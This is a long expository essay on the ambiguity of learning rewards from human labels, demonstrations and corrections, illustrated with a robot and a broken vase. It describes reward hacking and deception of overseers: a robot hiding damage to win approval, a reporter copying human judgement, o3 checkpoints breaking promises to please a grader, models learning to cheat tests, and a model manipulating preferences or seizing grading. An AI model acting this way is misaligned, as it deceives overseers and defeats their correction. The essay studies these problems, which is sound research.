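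They also assume that the total reward is a sum of separate rewards for each feature, which doesn't suit "breaking glass". If an intact glass has no penalty, the weight on glass must be 0, and if a broken clay pot has none, the weight on breakage must be 0 too. A broken glass then has no penalty either. The designer would have to add "broken glass" as a feature, which requires knowing the intended property in advance. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some preferences don't break down into features in this way.

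Demonstrations have a related gap, because people may fail to show a preference that they do have. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of a person who teaches a robot to carry coffee and concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the arm passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it. They express this by giving each feature i two numbers, a weight θᵢ for how much she cares about it and an attention level βᵢ:

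P(demonstration) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ·θᵢ·φᵢ), where φᵢ is the total of feature i over the demonstration.

A feature affects the demonstrator's behavior only through the product βᵢ·θᵢ of her attention to it and its weight. If distance to the vase has a weight of 5 but she pays no attention to it, her demonstrations look the same as if she paid full attention and the weight were 0.

Their robot looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were attending to them. It uses simulated demonstrations to estimate how much variation to expect, and a language model to discard features that most people wouldn't consider relevant. It then names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations that take that feature into account. When it learns the reward, it treats the new demonstrations mainly as evidence about the named feature.

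Twelve people tested three kinds of request on a real robot arm. The figures are average changes in the quality of the learned reward, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst and best test movements.

| What the robot did before asking | Change in reward quality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| Named the uncertain feature | +0.021 |

The difference is statistically significant but small, and it depends on how the learner weights the demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were not significant. The experimenters also chose the feature that the robot named, and it was always the right one, so the study didn't test whether the robot could detect it. Naming the feature did change what people did, and they overwhelmingly reported emphasizing it, whereas those who only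 watched the robot often misidentified the problem. But five people preferred the named feature, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance.

### Turning a few interventions into a rule

*OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) combines a correction with a reason for it. A person watches a robot controlled by a general-purpose model that takes camera images and a written instruction as input. When the robot is about to fail, she takes control, fixes the problem and describes it in words. A second model, which processes images and language, then proposes a rule that would explain why she intervened.

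The rule is a short program that computes a cost:

cost = gate · (correction + λ·task)

The gate is 1 when the rule applies and 0 otherwise. The correction term measures how far the situation is from what the person wanted, and the task term, weighted by λ, keeps the robot doing its task. If the robot hits a coffee machine while placing a mug, the gate might switch on near the machine and the correction term might penalize getting too close.

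Several rules usually fit one intervention, so the system tests each proposed rule against the recording. The rule must assign a higher average cost to the moments before the person took over than to those when she was in control. If the robot carried on afterwards, its later actions must also have a lower cost than the moments before she took over. The system must also detect the problem before the takeover. If a proposal fails, the model revises it. One rule must pass these tests on all interventions of the same kind.

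An intervention works like a small set of labels, because the moments before it count as disapproved and those during and after it as approved. A rule that penalized everything equally would not fit these labels. But the approved moments all come from the same scene, so they test only a few of the ways a rule could be too broad.

In simulation, the researchers gave the system 5 to 8 corrections for each of three kitchen tasks. Retraining the robot's main model on the same corrections raised success by 40 percent in the situations where the corrections took place, but unlike the system's rules, this improvement didn't carry over to new object positions or rooms. On a real robot, with 3 to 6 corrections per task, the system completed an average of 61.0 percent of each task, compared with 35.1 percent for the next-best method.

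On one simulated task, the system reached 84 percent success after 8 corrections, while a retrained model reached 28 percent. The paper gives two different accounts of how many corrections the retrained model had received, but nothing in it suggests fewer than 8.

The researchers also tested a rule learned from a single correction, about avoiding a coffee machine's steam handle, in ten new scenes. They steered the robot towards the handle each time, and the rule prevented all ten collisions. With only ten trials, that result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26 percent at 95 percent confidence. The rule was supposed to apply in every trial, so the test couldn't show whether it also stopped the robot when it shouldn't.

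The rules concern the positions of objects and parts. They don't explicitly represent contact forces or properties that the camera can't see, so "avoid hitting anything fragile" is hard to express. To apply a rule in a new scene, the model has to find the same kind of object again, and the supervisor's words influence which objects count. If she says "keep away from the vase", the robot may ignore a drinking glass, and if she says "keep away from the glass", it may ignore a vase.

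### What a reason leaves open

Suppose the supervisor penalizes the broken blue glass vase and adds, "because you broke glass". The label alone fits 16 conjunctions of the four attributes. If the robot assumes only that the attributes she named are required, four rules remain, because the object might also have to be blue, a vase or both. Ruling out the other 12 with labels alone would take more than one further label. If the robot also assumes that she named everything that matters, only the rule "broken and glass" remains.

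The remaining ambiguity is in the words. "Glass" might include a light bulb, a phone screen or a crystal bowl, and "broke" might include a chipped rim. Kripke's sceptic could doubt these words too. In practice, though, a robot with a pretrained language model has been trained on millions of sentences containing the word "glass", and these are much better evidence of how people use the word than one broken vase is of what she meant. The cases that remain uncertain are borderline ones, and the robot can still ask about those. This may also be why explanations steered the instruction-trained GPT-3 better than distinguishing examples did.

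A reason can also be inaccurate, since people simplify and forget exceptions. Suppose the supervisor later approves when the robot crushes empty jam jars for recycling. A rule against breaking glass no longer fits her labels, and the robot has to consider narrower rules, such as one against breaking glass that she wants to keep. It can do so only if it treated her reason as strong evidence and did not discard every other rule when she gave it.

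## Harm and the supervisor's disapproval

The jam jar example shows that a supervisor can be wrong about her own reasons. She can also be wrong about what happened, because she judges an event by what she sees of it. Candidate properties such as "breaking glass" and "breaking things people value" describe the event, while "whatever this supervisor would mark as bad" describes her judgement. This last property fits every label because she assigned the labels.

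1. Each label records the supervisor's judgement of an event.
2. The candidate assigns a penalty exactly when her judgement is disapproval.
3. It therefore agrees with all her labels, including the mistaken ones.
4. Any further label of the same kind also records her judgement, so it cannot count against the candidate either.

The argument depends on the labels being "of the same kind". A label that records something other than the supervisor's usual judgement could contradict the candidate, and most of the proposed remedies are attempts to obtain such labels.

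### Hidden and misjudged damage

Suppose the robot breaks a glass vase while the supervisor is out and sweeps the pieces behind the sofa. She comes home to a tidy room and approves. On another day the robot breaks an empty jam jar, and she mistakes the pieces for her good vase and disapproves.

| Event | Her label | "Breaking things people value" | "Whatever she would mark as bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
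| Vase broken in front of her | disapproved | penalty | penalty |
| Vase broken, pieces hidden | approved | penalty | none |
| Jam jar broken, mistaken for the vase | disapproved | none | penalty |
| Wooden chair touched | approved | none | none |

The two middle rows distinguish harm from the supervisor's disapproval, but her labels on them rule out harm, the intended property. Without those rows, both properties fit the labels.

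A learner that allows for mistakes still has this problem. Suppose it assumes that 5 percent of labels are wrong, and that five of the supervisor's 100 labels are. If harm is the true rule, these labels have a probability of 0.95^95 · 0.05^5, or about 2.4 in a billion. A rule that predicts every label, including the mistakes, from what the supervisor saw gives them a probability of 1, so the likelihood ratio is about 400 million to 1 in favour of that rule.

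The learner could instead combine the harm rule with an account of her errors, such as "she disapproves of broken valuables unless the pieces are out of sight". This combination predicts her labels just as well and still penalizes the hidden breakage. But the labels don't determine whether the learner should penalize the harm or the disapproval, and someone has to supply the account of her errors.

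A learner can adopt the disapproval rule only if its hypothesis class can represent what the supervisor notices. The four attributes in the vase example cannot represent this, which is an advantage of short feature lists. Camera images include this information, since they show whether she is in the room and whether there is glass on the floor.

### Corrupted reward signals

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study an agent that receives a reward signal which may differ from the true reward. One of their examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In symbols,

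observed reward in state s = C_s(true reward in s)

where C_s is a *corruption function* that can turn any true value into any other. Rewards run from 0 to 1.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that an agent that considers every reward function and every corruption function possible cannot guarantee a good result. Any world has a mirrored version in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function reverses the change. The agent observes the same signals in both worlds, so it behaves identically. If it collects G points of true reward over t steps in the original, it collects t − G in the mirrored world.

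Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could collect in the original world. The best total in the mirrored world is then t − m. The agent's regret is M − G in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirrored one. These add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. Since this holds for the world with the widest gap between M and m, the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

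In the vase example, the mirrored world is one where the supervisor's house is better with the vase broken and her labels are always the opposite of the truth. Nobody believes this, but it is consistent with the labels.

Everitt and colleagues then also assume that the designers have made certain states safe from corruption and that at most q of the others are corrupt. Even then, in some environments with 100 risky states, of which at most two are corrupt, an agent that tries to infer the true reward loses up to 0.99 points per step out of a possible 1. This happens because the agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the reading in the shower is too high, no reading taken elsewhere contradicts it.

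### Trusted labels and several supervisors

The result changes if the agent can learn about a state from somewhere else, for example by asking a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is good. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can then learn the true reward of every state if, for each one, it has either a report from a safe state or reports from more than 2q states, of which at most q are wrong. In the second case the majority is right, so three reports are enough when at most one can be wrong.

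A safe state corresponds to a trusted label. The supervisor might produce trusted labels by checking the house against an inventory after 20 of the robot's trips and looking behind the furniture. These labels mark the hidden breakage as bad, so they rule out the property "whatever she would mark as bad at a glance". They are still consistent with "whatever she would mark as bad after a search", which differs from harm in far fewer cases.

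The robot can also learn the wrong rule from the trusted labels. If it can tell inspection days from ordinary days, a rule such as "avoid visible damage on ordinary days and all damage on inspection days" fits both sets of labels. The theorem excludes this rule by assuming that each state has one true reward, wherever the report comes from. A designer can impose the same assumption by replacing the ordinary label with the trusted one whenever both exist, and by not announcing the inspections.

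Using several supervisors helps if their mistakes are independent. If each of five people independently misjudges an event 10 percent of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.9 percent of the time. But if all five watch the same camera and the pieces are behind the sofa, they all approve, and voting doesn't help. Everitt and colleagues think their limit on corrupt states is plausible for faulty sensors, but say that irrational behaviour and misjudgements by people probably need different assumptions.

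### Reporters that copy human judgement

A robot that hides the pieces has information that its supervisor lacks. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to disclose such information. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people judge whether the predicted video looks good. Some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predictor has to represent these changes internally to predict the video correctly.

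The proposed remedy is a *reporter*, an additional output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. Two reporters then fit all the training data:

- The *direct translator* converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that answer.

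The direct translator and the human simulator disagree only when the video would fool a person. Christiano and colleagues note that the human simulator is "in some sense the correct way to produce labels", because people produced them. If those people made even one mistake, training would favour the human simulator.

They consider three ways to get better labels, and describe a case in which each would fail.

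A trusted operator runs the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and then labels what really happened. If an observer checks for three possible software vulnerabilities and the operator uses a fourth, a reporter that copies the observer gets the label wrong. A reporter that checks for every vulnerability a human could think of gets it right, but still misses tampering based on physics that no human understands.

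Other AI systems could teach the labellers more about how the vault works, and the new labels would expose reporters limited to what people knew before. However, training a model to make good predictions may be much easier than turning its knowledge into explanations. In that case, a reporter that reasons only as well as the assisted labellers would fit all their labels but miss whatever else the predictor knows.

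The people who label the videos could replace their own model of the world with whichever one predicts the videos best. That model may not contain anything recognizable as a diamond, and then they could no longer answer the question.

Each of these methods, like waiting, reduces the set of cases that fool the labellers but doesn't eliminate it. If the supervisor finds the pieces behind the sofa a week later and changes her label, the robot can no longer fit her labels by hiding things for a day, but it can still fit them by avoiding only what she will eventually discover.

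Designers could also use something other than the labels to choose between the reporters. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since a reporter that uses only the video ignores most of that state. A human simulator can pass this test by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) instead uses a small classifier, called a probe, to look for patterns in a model's activations that indicate the truth even when its answers are misleading. But a probe trained on people's labels can also learn to predict what people would say.

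Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, so their counterexamples do not show that ordinary training would usually produce a human simulator. A household robot's tricks are within human understanding, so labels from someone who knows where the pieces went might well be enough.

### Telling values from errors

If the robot knew how the supervisor errs, it could work back from her labels to what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that her behaviour is not enough to determine how she errs. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. The learner sees only the behaviour π = p(R).

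For any behaviour π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward is. The resulting ambiguity about the reward can remain even when the learner has seen the person in every situation, unlike the ambiguity that Amin and Singh removed by changing the environment. Giving labels is also behaviour, so the result applies to the supervisor. The table shows four explanations of the same labels.

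| What she values | How her labels follow from it |
|---|---|
| Intact glass | She marks what she minds, with some oversights |
| Broken glass | She marks the opposite of what she minds, with the same oversights |
| Nothing | She gives these labels regardless |
| Giving exactly these labels | She does what she values, without error |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the first account is not simpler than the others, though most people would say it obviously is. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any account that fits the behaviour must be enough to compute it, so no account can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The accounts in the last two rows add only a few lines to that program, so they are close to the minimum. The second row adds two reversals to the first, so its length is almost the same.

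They also argue that the sensible account is longer than the minimum, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. For example, seeing an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems larger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible account is a single symbol. Counting running time as well as length does not remove the problem.

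The learner could ask the supervisor which of her labels were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and that some participants in a 1974 experiment changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Her answers would still be useful evidence, but the learner would have to assume how reliable they are.

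They conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions* about what people value or how they err, which observation cannot provide. People can judge each other's mistakes and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions.

The designer can rule out the reversed account by assuming only that the supervisor sometimes overlooks damage but never imagines it, since all her disapprovals are then reliable. However, her approvals are reliable only where she could not have missed any damage. For other events, the robot must still learn from penalties alone, which cannot eliminate rules that are too broad.

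Another approach is to measure the errors. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, collect people's behaviour on tasks whose true reward is known and train a model to predict the reward from the behaviour. In the vase example, an experimenter could tell the supervisor what each object in a test room is worth, let the robot damage some, and record her labels. The method learns how labels relate to damage without assuming she is rational. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data the method's predictions become as good as the behaviour allows.

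The guarantee holds only if people behave the same way in the later tasks. A supervisor who is careful in a test room may be careless at home, or more upset about her own vase. Even small differences can matter. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof that, when actions vary continuously, arbitrarily small mistakes in a model of someone's behaviour can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

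### Whether trained models follow the judge

As argued above, a model could learn to follow the judge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models learn to do this. In reinforcement learning, a *grader*, usually automated, scores the model's answers. A model that aims to please the grader and one that aims to do the task behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

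To separate them, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents stating the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models were unreleased checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, an older reasoning model, from a training run without safety training.

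| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the late checkpoint did what it believed the grader wanted, even though this went against what it believed the company's leadership wanted. The test had to set the two preferences against each other because, in earlier tests, the documents described only one party's preference and models inferred that the others wanted the same thing.

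The late checkpoint also sided with the grader more often than the early one on neutral matters of coding style. Training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues caution that their results hold only for the coding situations they tested, and that they cannot rule out an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents.

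This kind of failure may be harder to correct than the one in CoinRun, where moving the coin in a few levels was enough because the reward still depended on the coin. Here the reward always depends on the grader, so a model that predicts the grader correctly scores well on every new training example.

Teaching a model rules beforehand may not prevent the problem either. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow written principles, including never to game an evaluation. They then trained it on programming exercises whose tests it could cheat. Afterwards, they gave it problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating.

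Without the principles, the model's cheating rate on one set of these problems rose from 3 to 38 percent. The models trained on the principles also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward them for following the principles did not reduce the cheating. The principles still had some effect, since these models cheated less than the original model on short written tasks unlike the programming exercises.

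### Disapproval as the target

One response is that the robot should avoid disapproval itself, because some objections don't involve harm. If the supervisor simply dislikes the robot touching blue things, only her dislike makes it wrong, and a robot that looked for underlying damage would find none and carry on. Avoiding disapproval also requires no theory of harm, and a robot that defers to the supervisor's disapproval will stop when she objects, even if it has concluded that the vase was worthless.

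The case against this view concerns situations where the supervisor's judgement is missing or flawed. Højmark and colleagues argue that without a grader, a model that seeks approval has nothing to tie its behaviour to what its developers intended, and that with a flawed grader, it pursues what looks correct. Good results on safety tests would also mean less, since passing them is another way to win approval. At the extreme, such a model might try to take control of the grading.

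Armstrong and Mindermann describe a related danger. A robot that may influence the person can sometimes score better by changing what she wants than by doing what she wants. For example, a robot that minimizes disapproval could persuade her not to care about vases, and she would then label its behavior as good even if it broke them.

Much of the disagreement depends on which disapproval is meant. The supervisor's labels are a poor guide to harm when she sees only a tidy room, and would be a much better one if she knew everything the robot knows. Those informed labels would still cover her dislike of the robot touching blue things. But she can give them only if the robot tells her about the pieces behind the sofa, and a robot that avoids only the disapproval she expresses has a reason not to tell her.

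## Acting while several penalties still fit

The robot has to move around the house before anyone has removed all of this ambiguity. Sometimes it can do so safely because the same action is best under every penalty that fits the examples, as in the house that contains only blue glass vases. It needs a way to handle the ambiguity only when the best action differs between the remaining penalties.

### Three routes to the kitchen

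Suppose three candidates remain: "breaking glass", "breaking vases" and "touching blue objects". The robot considers them equally likely, and each carries a penalty of 10 points. On route 1 to the kitchen, the robot loses 1 point for its steps and breaks a clear drinking glass. On route 2, it loses 3 points for its steps and touches a blue plastic box. On route 3, it loses 10 points for its steps and touches nothing. The table gives the total points lost on each route.

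| Route | "Breaking glass" | "Breaking vases" | "Touching blue objects" | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (breaks the glass) | 11 | 1 | 1 | 4.33 | 11 | 8 |
| 2 (touches the box) | 3 | 3 | 13 | 6.33 | 13 | 12 |
| 3 (touches nothing) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A robot that minimizes the average loss takes route 1. A robot that minimizes the worst-case loss takes route 3, which is not the best route under any candidate. It gives up 9 points under two candidates to save 1 point under the other.

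The last column uses regret, which here means a route's cost minus the cost of the best route under the same candidate. If the supervisor minds broken glass, the best route costs 3, so route 1 has a regret of 8. The *minimax regret* rule picks the route with the smallest maximum regret, which is route 1.

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) applies this rule to whole policies when a learner knows only a set of possible rewards. If the chosen policy's maximum regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ, whichever reward in the set is true. Averaging over a prior does not guarantee this bound.

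However, regret depends on every available route, including ones the robot won't take. Suppose someone opens a fourth route on which the robot loses 0.6 points and breaks a blue clay vase. If the penalty is for breaking glass, this route is now the best, so the largest regret of route 1 rises to 10.4. Route 3's largest regret, 9.4, is now the smallest, so the robot switches from route 1 to route 3.

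A longer list of candidate rules does not always make the decision harder. After the first broken vase, 16 conjunctions fit the label. Route 1 is best under 12 of them, route 2 under three, and route 3 only under "avoid everything." To choose a route, the robot only needs to know which of these three groups contains the right rule.

### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, applied this kind of caution to rewards that a designer writes by hand. They treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, not as its definition. Their assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. In symbols,

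P(w | v, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ(v)) / Z(w)

Here w is one possible list of the true weights on the features, v is the list of weights the designer wrote, and M is the environment she had in mind. φ(v) is the average total of each feature when a robot follows v in M, and β measures how good she is at writing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of the exponential term over all the rewards she could have written.

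If M contains no lava, the total for lava is zero whatever she wrote. The weight on lava then cancels out of the formula and keeps its prior distribution, so the robot learns nothing from a written weight of 0 for lava. If several features always occur together in M, as glass and vases do in the house with only blue glass vases, only the sum of their weights matters.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in Lavaland, a set of simulated grid maps where a robot has to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. In the test maps, 5 percent of the cells were lava, which the designer had not considered. The researchers counted how many runs entered lava. In a second version, two sensors identified the terrain and always agreed during training, but the test maps contained cells that one sensor read as the target and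 the other as grass.

A robot that treated the written reward as the true one drove into the lava and the misleading cells. A robot that used inverse reward design sampled many weight lists from its distribution and planned for the worst of them. It reliably avoided both kinds of cell when its features identified each terrain directly.

The harder tests gave the robot no lava feature. It saw each cell as 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer wanted a reward of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and fitted a linear formula to 1,000 sampled cells. Many other formulas would have led to the same behaviour in training while assigning different rewards to lava, so the worst-case planner still steered around it.

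When the designer instead trained a program to classify each cell as dirt, grass or target, and attached the rewards to its output, all the robots did much worse. Such a program has no category for lava, so it is fairly likely to classify at least one lava cell as the target. It discards the evidence that the cell is unusual before the robot considers which rewards are possible.

### Where to put zero

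A worst-case planner needs a reference point for its rewards, and with these three routes the reference point determines which one it picks. Suppose the robot scores each route by how much it improves on route 2. Route 1 is 8 points worse under "breaking glass", and route 3 is 7 points worse under both "breaking glass" and "breaking vases". Route 2 scores 0 under every candidate, so it has the best worst case. But the robot would select route 1 if it measured from route 1, and route 3 if it measured from route 3. The reference route is always selected because no other route beats it under all three candidates.

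Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points. The first sets the starting state to zero, which tends to make an uncertain robot stay where it is. The second sets the robot's average experience in training to zero, which makes it prefer familiar terrain. The third adjusts each candidate reward for how much reward the environment offers under it. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training map. Minimax regret doesn't require choosing one reference point, because it compares each route with the best route under each candidate.

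The planner can also look for the worst case once per route or separately for every cell. If the robot breaks a drinking glass and then touches a blue cup, no single candidate penalizes both, so the worst case for the whole route is one penalty of 10, while a cell-by-cell planner counts 20. The cell-by-cell planner was still much more robust in the experiments, probably because the robot worked with a limited sample of weights. The whole-route method works only if a single sampled set of weights is pessimistic about every terrain at once.

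Worst-case planning treats every unfamiliar thing as a danger. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid "a giant pot of gold" as carefully as it avoids lava, and they expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential.

### Asking the designer to compare rewards

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) adds questions for the designer. The learner shows her a small set of reward functions, she picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in the training environment, and the learner updates its distribution over the true reward. It chooses the set for which it expects her answer to be most informative.

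Their example is a program that buys flights. The designer dislikes layovers and overnight flights, but her reward covers only price and layovers. The program picks the right flight in training but later buys a cheap overnight one. A question can reveal the omission by offering her two rewards that ignore layovers, one leading to a cheaper overnight flight and the other to a more expensive daytime flight. Neither flight is the one she wants most, but choosing the daytime flight shows that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight.

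The experiments used two tasks, choosing among 100 flights with 20 features each and navigating a 10-by-10 grid with 20 objects. The learner usually considered a million possible rewards and asked 20 questions. In one comparison with 10,000 possible rewards, five answers to small random questions were enough to produce better behaviour in new environments than the original method did. Carefully chosen questions did much better than random ones.

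The answers came from a simulated designer who made errors in exactly the way the learner assumed, so the learner might learn less from real designers. The method also cannot learn about a feature absent from the training environment, such as lava. Liampas's *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) addresses this by storing the environments the agent encounters during deployment and asking each question again in each one. Until the answers determine the reward, the agent plans for the worst case or subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average reward. Liampas reports that the agent adapted quickly to new features in simulated grids.

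### Questions that change the decision

A question can be informative without helping the robot choose a route. Suppose the robot may ask the supervisor about one event before it sets off. Each of the three questions in the table covers exactly one of the three candidates, so each gives the same amount of information, 0.92 bits. The costs assume that the robot makes the best use of the answer.

| Does she mind … | Average cost after the answer | Largest regret after the answer |
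|---|---|---|
| a broken drinking glass? | 1.67 | 0 |
| the robot touching a blue box? | 2.33 | 2 |
| a broken clay vase? | 4.33 | 8 |

The figures are 4.33 and 8 without a question, and the robot still takes route 1 if she doesn't mind about the clay vase, so asking about the vase is useless here. Asking about the drinking glass saves 2.67 points on average, so the robot should give up at most that many points for the answer. Information gain can still be a good criterion in other cases, since a robot that will face many unknown decisions may benefit from learning about vases now.

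Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, used regret to choose questions about side effects. In their example, a person asks a robot to turn off a switch in a building with doors, boxes and a carpet. The robot may change only the features that the person has explicitly permitted it to change. It first finds the best plan within those limits, then asks whether it may make other changes that would improve the plan. In the shorter *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2018), they report that their method is much faster than a more exhaustive search and finds better questions than the best known heuristic.

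A robot under this restriction begins with route 3, since nobody has permitted anything else. If it can ask about one side effect, it should ask about the glass, because the most it could lose is 7 points, if she forbids breaking the glass but would have allowed touching the box. Asking about the box could lose it 9. A robot that trusts the three candidates would conclude from "don't break the glass" that the box is safe, and would take route 2. Zhang and colleagues' robot would stay on route 3, because nobody has permitted it to touch the box. It loses 7 points if the candidates are right, but it won't touch a forbidden box if they are wrong.

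Sometimes every plan has a side effect that nobody has approved. For these cases, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, look for the order of questions that finds a safe plan, or proves that none exists, with the fewest questions on average. Suppose route 3 is blocked, and the supervisor would allow the broken glass with probability 0.9 and the touched box with probability 0.5. The robot needs 1.1 questions on average if it asks about the glass first and 1.5 if it asks about the box first.

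A robot can also prepare several plans and choose between them once it knows more. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) proves that the best k policies for a set of possible environments come from dividing the set into k parts and finding the minimax-regret policy for each part. If we treat the three candidates as environments, two policies are enough to reduce the largest regret to 0, with route 2 covering "breaking glass" and route 1 covering the other two. The robot can use the answer to the question about the drinking glass to choose between them.

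### How much the ambiguity can cost

Data fail Skalse and colleagues' test of ambiguity tolerance even if the rewards that fit lead to only slightly different results. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, replace the test with a number. They describe each use of a learned reward by a set of possible choices and a loss L(r, x), which is how much choice x would lose if r were the true reward. The learner picks the choice with the smallest worst-case loss over the set F of rewards that fit the feedback. They call that loss the *uninformativeness* of the feedback:

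I = min over x of max over r in F of L(r, x)

For planning, the loss is regret. The supervisor's feedback about the vases therefore has an uninformativeness of 8 for the choice among the three routes, and her answer about the drinking glass reduces it to 0. Most existing methods instead pick a reward that fits the feedback and act as if it were true. A robot that settled on "breaking glass" would take route 2 and could lose 12.

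Lazzati and Metelli built an algorithm that estimates how much a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the smallest and largest preference that fit the feedback and reports the midpoint, so the error is at most half the range. In their experiment, a simulated person drives along a three-lane road containing balls, squares and triangles, which she values at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The true strength of her preference for always steering right over always steering left was 0.39. The feedback consisted of one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories.

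The preferences that fit the feedback ranged from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm reported the midpoint, 0.2, with a possible error of 0.82. A method that picked any fitting reward could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. The range includes both negative and positive numbers, so six pieces of feedback had not established which way of driving she preferred. An ordinary method would have reported a single number without showing this uncertainty.

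The estimate that minimizes the worst-case error may not match any reward that fits. Under the three candidates, the penalty for a broken drinking glass is either 0 or 10, so that estimate is 5, which no candidate assigns.

### A distribution over a language model's objectives

Researchers have also applied this approach to language models. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, tried to infer what a model had learned to pursue from the text it writes. They trained small open models to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew the true objective. For each prompt, they paired the trained model's text o⁺ with the original model's text o⁻. The inferred reward is a weighted sum of the features in the model's own representation of a text, and

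P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · θ·(φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻))))

where φ gives the features, θ the weights and α a fixed scale. Instead of one best θ, the method estimates a probability distribution over θ. It divides the pairs into five rounds and uses the distribution from each round as the prior for the next.

Bou and colleagues compared a single round with all five for one model, Llama-3.2-1B. They measured the spread of the distribution by the log determinant of its covariance matrix, which falls as the range of plausible weights shrinks. It fell from −196 after one round to −897 after five, while the share of pairs predicted correctly hardly changed, from 76.0 to 75.2 percent. Accuracy on the pairs was therefore almost no guide to how much ambiguity remained.

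They then trained the original model on the average reward from each round. With the first round's reward, the model avoided toxic words by writing broken fragments unrelated to the prompt. With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

The spread of the distribution, or how much the plausible rewards disagreed, was also useful as a warning. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tested which signal best identified the affected texts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the spread scored 0.86 to 0.88, the average reward about 0.63 to 0.7, and the toxicity classifier at most 0.58.

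A narrow distribution can be wrong, though. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same result whether the data are processed in one round or five, so any narrowing that comes from splitting the same data into rounds is a product of the approximation. Bou and colleagues also list as a limitation that they consider only weighted sums of fixed features. If the true objective is not such a sum, the distribution can still narrow around a wrong answer.

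### Too many candidates

Any worst-case method gets more pessimistic as its hypothesis class grows. Suppose the robot also considers a rule against walking on the carpet, which it crosses on route 3. The worst cases for the three routes are now 11, 13 and 20, so the robot takes route 1 and breaks the glass. Because every route violates some candidate rule, the robot picks the route with the fewest steps, as if it had never received a label.

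If the penalty could be as high as 50 and failing to reach the kitchen means a loss of 15, the robot stands still, because every route has a worst-case loss above 50. Minimax regret gives the same result, since the largest regret is 14 for standing still and at least 48 for every route.

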